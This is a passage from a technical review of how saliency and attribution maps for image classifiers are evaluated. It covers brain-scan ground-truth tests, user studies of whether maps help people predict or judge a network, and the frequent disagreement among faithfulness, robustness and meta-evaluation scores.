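Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, chose a target that a network could predict from only one region of the brain, so they knew which region an explanation should highlight without altering the scans. The volume of the caudate, a structure deep in the brain, was unsuitable by itself because a network can partly predict it from the size of the whole brain. They therefore measured many other regions, extracted the main patterns of variation, and subtracted from the caudate's volume whatever those patterns predicted. The remainder depends mainly on the caudate itself.

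They tested this on about 45,000 scans by blanking out the region and retraining the network. For the caudate, the share of variance that the network could predict fell from 0.88 to 0.03. The brain stem was an exception, where the share fell only from 0.77 to 0.31.

The authors then ranked all brain regions by the map's values and counted a hit if the correct region was among the top three. The table shows the share of hits for Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and at the end of the third of the network's four layer groups.

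| Measurement to predict | Grad-CAM, third group | Grad-CAM, last layer | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, intensity | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Putamen, intensity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.08 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
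| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

Moving Grad-CAM by one group of layers changes its score from 8% to 84% for the caudate and from 65% to 6% for the hippocampus. Someone who tested only one structure would reach a confident but wrong conclusion about which layer to use. Neither layer is reliable, while SmoothGrad found the right region almost every time.

Relevance propagation did badly in another way. With one common set of rules, it strongly marked places more than 2 cm from the target in 22% to 98% of scans, depending on the measurement. Siegel and colleagues treat anything marked outside the target region as an error of the explanation method, but their supplement gives a reason to doubt this. The corrected volume measures the size of the caudate relative to the rest of the brain, so the network may need to look there to predict it. They reply that a map should prioritize regions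 directly related to the target. A medical user can reasonably want that, but it is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

The description of the blanking test is also ambiguous, giving the margin blanked around each region as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. If the margin was 20 mm, the test doesn't rule out that the network used nearby tissue outside the 2 mm margin of the scoring outlines, which would be scored as wrong.

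Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on ImageNet photographs with outlined objects and found nearly the opposite order. Grad-CAM and relevance propagation did well, and SmoothGrad did worse. They conclude that the first two methods suit natural photographs but fail on brain scans. That may be right, but they also processed the maps differently. On the brain scans they used absolute values and kept the top 1% of each map, while on the photographs they discarded negative values and kept the top 5%. Yang and colleagues found that absolute values help SmoothGrad, so discarding negative values may have put it at a disadvantage on the photographs. The outlines also differ, because those on the scans mark where the answer had to come from, while those on the photographs mark only where the object is.

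## Testing maps on people

Explanation maps are meant for people, so some researchers test them on people. Papers often call the result "interpretability", but they use the word for at least four outcomes. People may like a map and rate it as clear or convincing. They may trust the classifier more after seeing the map. They may become better at predicting what the classifier will do with a new image. Or they may make better decisions, for example by noticing when the classifier is wrong.

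### Predicting a network's answers

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether maps help people predict a network's output. They took a VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further to detect 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC photographs. The network gives each kind a score between 0 and 1 and reports the object if the score passes a threshold. Its average precision on new photographs was 0.74. They didn't push it to the best possible performance, because they wanted people to learn its weaknesses as well as its strengths. The maps came from relevance propagation, using a rule that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1.

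The 64 participants all had a technical background. Half saw maps, and some in each half also saw a bar chart of the network's scores. Everyone judged the same 14 photographs, seven for "cat" and seven for "horse". Each photograph came with 12 similar ones from the training set, labelled with the network's result: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. The map group saw a map beside each of these examples but not for the photograph they were judging, so a map couldn't reveal the answer. Participants then said whether the network would report the animal and listed features they thought it was sensitive to. They earned £8, plus £0.50 for each correct prediction.

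People who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, and people who did not predicted 55.1% correctly (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, that is 8.5 correct answers compared with 7.7. The bar charts made no significant difference, and participants were about equally confident in every condition.

Even 60.7% is a poor result for this set of photographs. The network classified 10 of the 14 as containing the animal, six correctly and four incorrectly, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71.4%. Participants didn't know this proportion, but they could see that the network had classified nine of every 12 examples as containing the animal.

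Alqaraawi and colleagues give two sets of figures for the photographs that the network got wrong. In the results, participants predicted 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses. In the conclusion, the figures are 49.2% and 43.8%. The two sets fit together if the second covers only the 32 people who saw maps. Subtracting that group from the total then gives the accuracy of the others:

| Network's result | With maps | Without maps |
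|---|---|---|
| Correct detection (6 photographs) | 79.7% | 79.2% |
| False alarm (4) | 49.2% | 44.5% |
| Miss (4) | 43.8% | 29.7% |
| All 14 | 60.7% | 55.1% |

On this reading, the maps helped mostly with misses and hardly at all when the network was right. But this reading depends on four photographs, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about each kind of result separately.

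### Noticing features without predicting outputs

The maps affected what participants wrote much more than how accurately they predicted. Alqaraawi and colleagues sorted the features participants mentioned into those a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline, and general attributes, such as background, colour or image quality. Features a map could highlight made up 83.9% of those mentioned by participants who saw maps and 54.6% of those mentioned by participants who didn't. Whether someone saw maps accounted for about 30% of the variation in this share and about 6% of the variation in prediction accuracy.

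This doesn't show that people learned which features the network used, because the coding recorded only the kind of feature they named. Any map that outlines a horse might lead people to write about its legs, whether or not the network used them.

Even knowing the right features may not be enough to predict an output. Suppose the legs add 0.3 to the score for "horse", the head adds 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5. The network outputs "horse" when both are visible but not when grass hides the legs. Someone who has learned only that legs and heads matter can't tell whether the head alone is enough. In a real network the features also interact, and their sizes and angles vary from photograph to photograph.

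Alqaraawi and colleagues add that contrast or lighting may affect the score, but a map can't highlight either and may even draw attention away from them. Maps of images where the network missed the object were also of little use as examples, because they usually highlighted very little and couldn't show which feature was absent.

### When knowing where to look is enough

Maps can help much more if the network follows a simple rule. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues trained participants on five images at a time, showing the network's answer for each. After each of three sessions, participants predicted the network's answers for seven new images without seeing maps. One control group trained without maps, and another saw saliency maps in the older sense, made without the classifier. The study had 1,150 participants, and the three main comparisons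 use 723 of them, about 30 per condition.

The table gives the average accuracy over the three sessions.

| Training condition | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Kit foxes and red foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map made without the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Input gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

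The network for huskies and wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. A Grad-CAM map that marks snow reveals nearly the whole rule, which participants could apply to new photographs. The leaves came from two plant families that people can't distinguish by overall shape, so a map could direct them to veins or edges. None of the six tested methods helped significantly with the foxes.

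Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail when the marked regions look alike in both classes. A map may mark the ears of both foxes without showing whether their width or pointed tips matter. In their data, maps tended to be less useful when the marked regions were more similar, which fits this explanation. But the comparison covers only three tasks, which also differ in their networks and images.

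The deletion test, a common test of faithfulness, didn't predict which maps would help people understand the classifier. Some of the least useful methods for huskies and leaves had among the best deletion scores.

### Accepting or rejecting an answer

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) measured how participants decided whether a ResNet-34 network had labelled a photograph correctly. All participants saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence score. The control group saw only these. Each of the other groups also saw either a Grad-CAM map, an Extremal Perturbation map, the three most similar training images with the predicted label, or a heat map from a separate program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. The main study had 320 lay participants, 161 for ImageNet and 159 for dog breeds.

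On the ImageNet photographs, people were right 72.58% of the time with Grad-CAM and 72.44% without a map. The similar training images raised accuracy to 76.08%. On the dogs, Grad-CAM users scored 60.56% and the control group 61.71%, which is not a significant difference. Extremal Perturbation significantly reduced accuracy, to 56.67%.

These figures come from a set in which the network was wrong on two thirds of the images, half of them deliberately altered to fool it. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated accuracy without the altered images, reweighting the rest to match ImageNet, where the network is usually right. Accuracy was 84.79% with confidence scores alone and up to 88.77% with a heat map. The measured benefit of heat maps in this experiment is therefore either almost zero or up to about four percentage points, depending on which images are included and how they are weighted.

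A shift towards accepting labels could produce such a difference. Suppose one person accepts 80% of correct labels and rejects 60% of wrong ones, while another accepts 90% and rejects 50%. If a third of the labels are correct, the first person is right more often, at 66.7% against 63.3%. If three quarters are correct, the second is right more often, at 80% against 75%. Nguyen and colleagues found that people with explanations tended to accept more labels, except for the group whose heat maps did not depend on the classifier, which tended to reject more. That group still did better than the confidence-only group on the natural mix, so the benefit of a heat map need not come from information about the classifier.

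They also checked whether automatic scores could replace the human test. The strongest correlation with human accuracy was 0.22, for the overlap between the Grad-CAM map and the object's box on ImageNet, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. For the other combinations of method and dataset, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. These figures cover only photographs that the network classified correctly, so they don't show whether a well-placed map helps people catch mistakes.

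### Believing, predicting and deciding

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, 950 in all. One task showed a single prediction with its map and asked whether the prediction was correct. In another, participants saw maps for four classes and had to pick the one for the correct class. They also had to pick the class that the network had predicted. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to rely on the maps. These are the results for Grad-CAM on photographs of birds:

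| What participants did | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Identified the network's prediction from four maps | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Identified the correct class from four maps | 71.2% | 26.4% |

When the network was wrong, people identified its prediction more than half the time, but they identified the correct class barely more often than the 25% expected from guessing. So they could partly predict the network without making better decisions. They also believed most of its wrong predictions, so high trust would be poor evidence that a map is useful.

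Kim and colleagues attribute this belief to confirmation bias, a tendency to accept evidence for what one already thinks. They compared the results with chance rather than with a group that saw no maps, because without class names such a group would have had no basis for answering. The study therefore can't show how much of the belief came from the maps. The maps probably contributed, since Nguyen and colleagues found that most explanations increased acceptance.

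### Ratings and preferences

In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) compared nine methods on "predictability", "reliability" and "consistency". The scores came from surveys with about 20 to 25 responses each, although their names suggest properties of the methods. No group worked without maps. The participants knew some machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods.

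For "predictability", participants saw maps for four classes and chose the one for the true class. This is the last task in Kim and colleagues' results table, and it doesn't involve predicting the network's output on a new image. For "reliability", participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the maps justified a wrong classification. For "consistency", they rated whether the maps for five photographs of the same bird species marked similar parts.

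Grad-CAM came first on predictability, with 43.9%, but last on consistency, with a mean rating of 3.22. FullGrad, which combines gradients from several layers, had the highest consistency rating, 4.51, but scored only 23.7% on predictability, just below chance. The reliability ratings ranged only from 3.11 to 3.38, with standard deviations above 1, so the order of the methods means little. A high consistency rating doesn't show that a map explains the network, since an edge filter could also get one.

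Ratings can fail to reveal even a technical error. In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* (2025), Manz, Bäcker and colleagues asked 15 pathologists to rate five methods for a network that grades prostate cancer. Each method had one overlay for a chosen grade and a general one for all grades. During the study, the researchers discovered that Grad-CAM's general overlay was inverted, so it highlighted the areas that mattered least. The pathologists still ranked Grad-CAM second, behind Grad-CAM++. They may have relied on the overlay for a chosen grade, which they preferred in 33 of 44 evaluations.

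In 27 of the 44 evaluations, pathologists agreed that the explanations improved trustworthiness, and in 29 they agreed that the explanations were helpful. Manz and colleagues conclude that the methods can improve the usefulness and acceptance of AI. But they had no comparison group without explanations, didn't measure whether the pathologists graded more accurately, and chose slides on which the network was mostly right. The study is evidence of what these pathologists liked, but it can't confirm or contradict the earlier results on prediction and decisions.

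Other studies test whether people can read a map or recognize what it marks. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants said which object in a photograph a map pointed to. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants tried to name an object from the parts of the image that a map left visible. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students instead rated whether a map gave enough information and made them trust the classification, though more trust is an improvement only if it is warranted.

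*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) comes closer to the question Alqaraawi and colleagues asked. Participants learn to predict a simulated classifier's output from heat maps that overlap with the truly relevant part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The data are time series, but the same design with photographs could help distinguish maps that fail because they mark the wrong place from maps that mark the right place but still don't help people.

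### What a user study has to report

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies that tested explanation maps for images on people. Of these, 47 included a condition without explanations for comparison. Maps helped in 55.3% of the 47, did harm in 29.8% and had no effect in 70.2%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can find different effects under different conditions.

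The effect depended partly on whether the classifier was right. Maps usually helped people judge or predict the classifier's answers only when those answers were wrong. When people had to classify the image themselves, maps usually helped only if the classifier was right. The reconstructed figures from Alqaraawi and colleagues fit the first pattern, but they aren't independent support because that study is one of the 68.

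A paper has to state how many of its images the network got wrong and how the researchers chose the images. Alqaraawi and colleagues avoided images with very high scores, which pilot participants found too easy, and images with scores near the threshold, which people could hardly predict. A random sample might have given a different result.

Readers also need to know what participants saw, including whether the maps came with the test images or only with the training examples. Without a group that sees no maps, a study can compare maps but can't show that any of them helped. A second control, with heat maps made without the classifier, can show whether people benefit from information about the classifier or just from having part of the image highlighted. Müller also found that 14.7% of the studies did not report the network, 16.2% did not describe the participants, and only 52.9% reported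 a statistical analysis of human performance.

How the maps are presented can also affect the answers. In early tests for *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), participants saw one map at a time, and their responses varied widely and depended strongly on the order of the maps. The main study showed the maps side by side instead. Colours matter too, particularly if users already associate them with something else. Manz and colleagues used red for the areas that mattered most to the network, which confused the pathologists because red usually marked malignant tissue.

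## Whether evaluation scores agree with one another

Papers usually present scores from deletion tests, randomization tests, annotations and user studies as measurements of a quality such as "sensitivity" or "fidelity". When two papers rank the same methods differently, it may be because they use the same word for different qualities.

### What the names mean

"Sensitivity" has at least three technical meanings. One is an axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues. If an image differs from the baseline in only one pixel and the two have different scores, that pixel must get a nonzero attribution. Another is Ancona and colleagues' sensitivity-n, a family of tests with one for each number of pixels $n$. A method passes the test for $n$ if the attributions of any $n$ pixels add up to the fall in the score when those pixels are set to zero.

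In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, max-sensitivity is a fault. It is the largest change in the map $R$ that a change of size $r$ or less in the image can cause:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|R(x')-R(x)\|$$

Sensitivity-n and max-sensitivity can conflict, as in the classifier with weights 1, 4 and −2 and pixel values 5, 0 and 1. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 5, but the input gradient gives that pixel a value of 1, so it fails sensitivity-1. The gradient is the same for every image, so its max-sensitivity is 0, the best possible score. Gradient times input gives the first pixel a value of 5 and passes sensitivity-n for every $n$, but changing the second pixel by 0.1 changes its map by 0.4, so its max-sensitivity is above 0.

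Other papers also differ in what they call "sensitivity". *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) uses "sensitivity check" for reactions a map should have, such as changing when the weights change. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) lists "sensitivity" as another name for stability. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) applies the word to the randomization tests but describes their purpose partly as ensuring that a map "remains stable when subjected to small perturbations". A map should change in the parameter randomization test, so a reader who followed this description could mistake a failure for a pass. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, "sensitivity" is the name of an explanation method, the absolute input gradient.

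"Fidelity", "faithfulness" and "correctness" are close to synonyms. Xu-Darme and colleagues treat them as synonyms and define correctness as "the adequacy between the explanation and the model behaviour". "Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics" defines fidelity as how well an explanation "agrees with the way the model actually works", but reserves "faithfulness" for one particular fidelity score. Ye and Farnia instead use "fidelity" to mean closeness to the unsmoothed map.

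"Reliability" can describe a map or a score. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses it for scores and defines it as "the consistency of results a test produces", while validity is the extent to which a test measures what it should. In Samuel and colleagues' surveys, people rated maps for "reliability" and "consistency".

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023) tried to bring order to this vocabulary in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, with twelve properties that all begin with "co". Six concern the content of an explanation:

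- correctness, or faithfulness to the model
- completeness, or how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers
- consistency, which requires identical inputs to get identical explanations
- continuity, which requires similar inputs to get similar explanations
- contrastivity, or how well the explanation separates one class from another
- covariate complexity, or how complicated the features in the explanation are

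Compactness, composition and confidence concern the explanation's presentation, and context, coherence and controllability concern the user. The list these terms come from also includes "completeness", which Sundararajan and colleagues had already used to mean that attributions add up to a difference in score.

Nauta and colleagues also examined how more than 300 papers evaluated the explanation methods they introduced. One in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, such as selected example pictures, and one in five tested the method on users. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) cites the one-in-three figure as a sign of how much room authors have to report selectively.

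Software has its own categories. Quantus, a library with more than 35 scores, uses six: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, randomisation, complexity and axiomatic. The same test can therefore appear under different headings:

| What the tester does | Quantus | Li and colleagues | Xu-Darme and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes or restores pixels | Faithfulness | Faithfulness | Correctness |
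| Randomizes the weights | Randomisation | Sensitivity check | Correctness |
| Changes the image slightly | Robustness | Stability | Stability |
| Compares the map with human data | Localisation | Localization | Plausibility |

When two "correctness" scores conflict in a study, one may come from a deletion test and the other from a randomization test, which belong to different categories in Quantus.

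### Maps, scores and settings

Two methods can give different maps for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this "the disagreement problem", and Elangovan and Ting cite that paper's finding that 84% of practitioners had encountered conflicting explanations. This doesn't show that either map is wrong, since the two methods may measure different things, as the gradient and gradient times input do.

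Two scores can rank the same maps differently, and so can one score when a setting such as the fill colour changes. These are disagreements about which map is better, so computing more maps won't resolve them.

Elangovan and Ting's own experiment has more than one of these problems. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared maps from early and late in training, using 2,430 images that every network classified correctly at both stages. Their main measure of stability was the overlap between the two maps after discarding values below 20% of the range. They also reported the correlation between the maps.

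| Network | Layer-CAM overlap | Layer-CAM correlation | Grad-CAM++ overlap | Grad-CAM++ correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

One study concludes that the ranking of the networks reverses between the two explanation methods, but by overlap only the top two change places, and ResNet50V2 is last with both. The ranking changes more between the measures. With either method, the order by correlation is exactly the opposite of the order by overlap, so ResNet50V2 ranks first by correlation.

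Large highlighted areas could explain this. If two unrelated maps each highlight a share $p$ of the image, their expected overlap is about $p/(2-p)$. Unrelated maps that each cover 87.5% of an image would overlap by about 0.78, as much as the best result in the table (0.777). Such wide areas are plausible with a threshold of only 20%. Reporting the area would have shown whether the best result was high or close to chance.

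### Three kinds of reliability

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics" (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues) borrows its approach from psychological testing. In its analogy, the classifier is the person taking the tests, each explanation method is a test, and each image is a rater who administers all of them. The evaluation score being checked is used to mark the tests.

The study used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a small convolutional network with 86% accuracy on that dataset. It compared the absolute gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (a form of relevance propagation) and a version of SHAP, with an edge filter as a control. It checked two scores. AOPC is the average fall in the class score as pixels are removed, and the study measured it in both removal orders. The faithfulness score is the correlation between each pixel's value in the map and the fall in the class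 score when that pixel alone is replaced. Replacement pixels had either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

*Inter-rater reliability* asks whether a score ranks the methods in the same order on every image. The statistic is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. With only two methods and many images, alpha is about $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of images with the more common ranking. A split of 60 to 40 gives 0.04, 80 to 20 gives 0.36, and 90 to 10 gives 0.64. Researchers often call a value below 0.65 unreliable, so even a 90 to 10 split between two methods falls just short.

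The values without the edge filter were all far below that:

| Score | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness score | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Including the edge filter raised the highest alpha from 0.37 to 0.48, because the scores ranked the filter more consistently than they ranked the real methods. Alpha therefore depends on which methods are compared, and adding a method that is obviously different from the others can raise it.

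The average ranking can be reliable even when alpha is low. With 10,000 images, a split of 60 to 40 leaves no doubt about which of two methods scores better on most images. But the average is little help in deciding which map to trust on the next image. Rankings may also differ between images for good reasons. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores depended on the class. Frogs, for example, got better results than other classes on some scores and worse on others.

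*Inter-method reliability* measures whether the scores of different methods rise and fall on the same images. The average correlation between pairs of methods ranged from 0.13 for the faithfulness score to 0.67 for AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first. High values are supposed to be good, but a useless score that ignored the map and reported only the classifier's confidence in the original image would have a correlation of 1, because every method would get the same value on each image.

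*Internal consistency* is the extent to which different scores agree about the maps from one method. The faithfulness score and AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first had correlations between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the method. Versions of AOPC that removed pixels in the same order but filled them in differently had correlations between 0.57 and 0.77.

The correlations between the two removal orders ranged from 0.11 to 0.77, but they may not indicate agreement. A high AOPC indicates a good explanation when the most relevant pixels are removed first, but a bad one when the least relevant are removed first. If the table correlates the raw scores, as its labels suggest, two valid tests should correlate negatively. The positive correlations could arise because some images lose their class score quickly whichever pixels are removed.

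The ranking of the methods also reversed between the two removal orders. Gradient times input and SHAP did best when the most relevant pixels were removed first. When the least relevant were removed first, the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times input came last. The reversal depends at least partly on how "least relevant" is defined. Gradient times input gives the three-pixel classifier's pixels the values 5, 0 and −2, so the least relevant pixel is the third if negative values rank lowest, but the second if values near zero do. Tomsett and colleagues removed the most negative pixels first, which should raise the class score because those pixels are evidence against the class. But the network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the probability could hardly rise on those. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, the maps with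 negative values did better than a random order.

Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset. They present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong and recommend repeating the checks for each new case. "Classification Metrics for Image Explanations" reuses two of the three checks. "Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification" (2023) also uses Krippendorff's alpha, but tries to raise it by changing how the classifier is trained. Raising it this way could show that part of the inconsistency comes from the classifier, though it wouldn't help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

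### Scores for the same quality

The largest comparison of scores is LATEC, a benchmark from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024). It applies 17 explanation methods and 20 scores to photographs, medical volumes and three-dimensional point clouds, in 7,560 combinations. Eleven scores are for faithfulness, six for robustness and three for complexity, which is meant to capture how concise a map is.

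For each method, Klein and colleagues measured how much its rank varied within a group of scores. Four scores that rank a method 2nd, 3rd, 2nd and 3rd agree closely, while ranks of 1st, 16th, 4th and 12th show no more agreement than random ranks would. Random ranks among 17 methods have a standard deviation of about 4.9 places, and the researchers tested whether the actual variation was significantly smaller.

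On images, the scores agreed in a large majority of cases about Kernel SHAP, DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients. For occlusion, gradient times input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT, agreement was significant in only about 27% of cases. At the test's 10% significance level, random ranks would show significant agreement in about 10% of cases. The ranks in the other 73% aren't necessarily random, because a test with only a few scores can easily miss real agreement. Some of the difference between methods may come from their ranks, because a method near the top of a list has less room to move than one in the middle.

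Klein and colleagues found about the same level of disagreement for every network and dataset they tested. They propose using many scores and reporting the spread of a method's ranks along with the average. This is more informative than a single score, but the average still depends on which scores are included. At least six of the eleven faithfulness scores remove or restore pixels in sequence, so this approach has more weight in the average than any other approach to faithfulness.

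Agreement between scores can also be misleading. The three complexity scores almost never disagreed, and they rated Grad-CAM and similar maps as especially complex, although these maps look compact and tidy. Klein and colleagues attribute this to the way the scores treat each pixel separately from its neighbours. One cell of a 7 by 7 map covers 1,024 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide, so such a score can rate that single patch as more complex than 100 specks scattered across the image.

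When two scores conflict, maps that are wrong by design can show which one to distrust. Xu-Darme and colleagues included two such maps in a test on 50 photographs. One, Fake-CAM, has the value 1 everywhere except in the top left corner, and the other is a dot in the centre of the image. The table shows two scores for correctness and one for stability. The stability score measures the largest change in the map relative to a small change in the image. Lower is better in every column.

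| Map | Deletion | Average drop | Change in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3.81 | 0.04 | 2.99 |
| Input gradient | 5.84 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 13.94 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Centre dot | 15.88 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Fake-CAM | 24.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Fake-CAM has the worst deletion score and the best average drop. The deletion score is the correct one here, because Fake-CAM ignores both the image and the network. The stability score is also misleadingly good for Fake-CAM. Xu-Darme and colleagues therefore propose a version that takes the network's behaviour into account, under which Fake-CAM scores 3.70 and no other map scores above 0.61.

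Maps from a method called ML-FEM best matched records of where people looked, with a correlation of 0.57 compared with 0.39 for SmoothGrad, but ML-FEM's deletion score was much worse, at 13.07. The correlation measures plausibility and the deletion score measures faithfulness, so this conflict doesn't count against either score.

### The same score under other settings

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, used only pixel-removal tests. They ranked eight explanation methods on 13 combinations of network and dataset, each in both removal orders, for a total of 26 rankings. The datasets contained satellite images and photographs of food, scenes and ImageNet objects.

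The rankings differed widely between networks, datasets and removal orders. Rong and colleagues designed ROAD to make rankings agree between the two removal orders, but it did no better than simple fills on this broader set of cases. This is a serious limitation for ROAD because the original evidence for it came mostly from CIFAR-10.

But the rankings were very consistent between different stages of the same training run. The weights change during training, so a ranking made mostly of noise should have changed as well. Differences in the rankings between networks or datasets therefore seem to be repeatable effects of the network or dataset used. This fits with the low alphas in Tomsett and colleagues' study, because a ranking averaged over many images can be stable even if the rankings for individual images differ.

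Duan and colleagues combine the 26 rankings into one, called Meta-Rank. For each pair of methods, they take the share $p$ of cases in which one beats the other and convert it to $\log(p/(1-p))$. A method that wins 13 of 26 cases gets 0, and one that wins 20 gets 1.2. A combined ranking protects against a lucky choice of setting, but someone explaining a single network needs the ranking for that network, which the combined ranking may hide.

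### Ignoring small disturbances and reacting to large ones

A direct way to look for noise is to disturb the evaluation slightly and see whether the score changes. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a test based on this idea. A good score should stay much the same after a disturbance too small to affect the classifier's prediction, and should change after one large enough to alter the prediction. A minor disturbance might shift each pixel by up to 0.001 in either direction, or multiply every weight by a random number very close to 1. A disruptive one adds up to 1 to each pixel or multiplies the weights by numbers that vary widely.

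MetaQuantus calculates four numbers, each from 0 to 1, and averages them. Two use a statistical test to compare the scores before and after each kind of disturbance. Another is the share of ranks that stay the same after a minor disturbance. The last is the share of maps that get a worse score after a disruptive one. These are some of the ImageNet results, with the disturbance applied to the image and then to the weights:

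| Score | Same rank after minor disturbance | Worse score after disruptive disturbance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Pixel flipping | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.57, 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Pointing game | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.20, 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.75, 0.77 | 0.57, 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Parameter randomization | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.72, 0.54 | 0.70 |
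| Max-sensitivity | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.45, 0.02 | 0.61 |

Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of pixels and correlates the fall in the class score with the sum of the map's values in each group. The ImageNet test ranked three explanation methods, so random ranking would keep the same rank a third of the time. After a disturbance that didn't change the prediction, faithfulness correlation did no better, keeping the same rank 34% and 33% of the time. This is the clearest evidence of noise in any of these studies. Some of the changes might be harmless swaps between nearly identical maps, but pixel flipping kept about 71% of the ranks for the same three methods.

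The overall value is harder to interpret. As a check, Hedström and colleagues included a dummy score that always returned the same numbers. It got full marks for ignoring minor disturbances and none for reacting to disruptive ones, so it averaged 0.5. Faithfulness correlation is below this, and the pointing game is only just above it. When the weights were disturbed in the tests on handwritten digits, the pointing game got exactly the same four numbers as the dummy. Hedström and colleagues suggest that the annotated area is often so large that even a scattered map can score well.

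The assumption that a disruptive disturbance should worsen a score doesn't hold for every quality that a score can measure. When the network's weights were disrupted, max-sensitivity clearly changed, but it got worse for only 2% of maps. The maps of a broken network may be more stable, in which case the score was right and MetaQuantus gave it a lower rating for a correct result.

Hedström and colleagues report that scores in the same category resemble each other more than scores in different categories, and contrast this with the low correlations that Tomsett and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because MetaQuantus compares how scores react to disturbances, and two scores can react in the same way but rank explanation methods in opposite orders.

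Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, used MetaQuantus to test a possible improvement. They scored a map, reversed its ranking of the pixels, scored it again and took the difference. On small pictures of clothing, pixel flipping got an overall value of 0.80 with this method and 0.58 when they subtracted a random map's score instead. The two localization scores they tested hardly changed.

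For pixel flipping, reversing the map means removing the pixels in the opposite order, so the new score is the difference between the average class scores for the two orders. If one image averages 0.7 in one order and 0.3 in the other, and a more fragile image averages 0.5 and 0.1, both get 0.4. The subtraction removes the effect of how easily each image loses its class, which may have caused the odd positive correlations between removal orders in the earlier study.

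### Telling noise from a real difference

There is good reason to expect evaluation scores to disagree, since they measure different qualities. Li and colleagues compared methods on measures that included faithfulness, localization and stability. They found no method that was best on all of them, although Grad-CAM and RISE did fairly well on most. Hedström and colleagues add that a faithful map can be too complex for its user, so a method may gain on one quality by losing on another.

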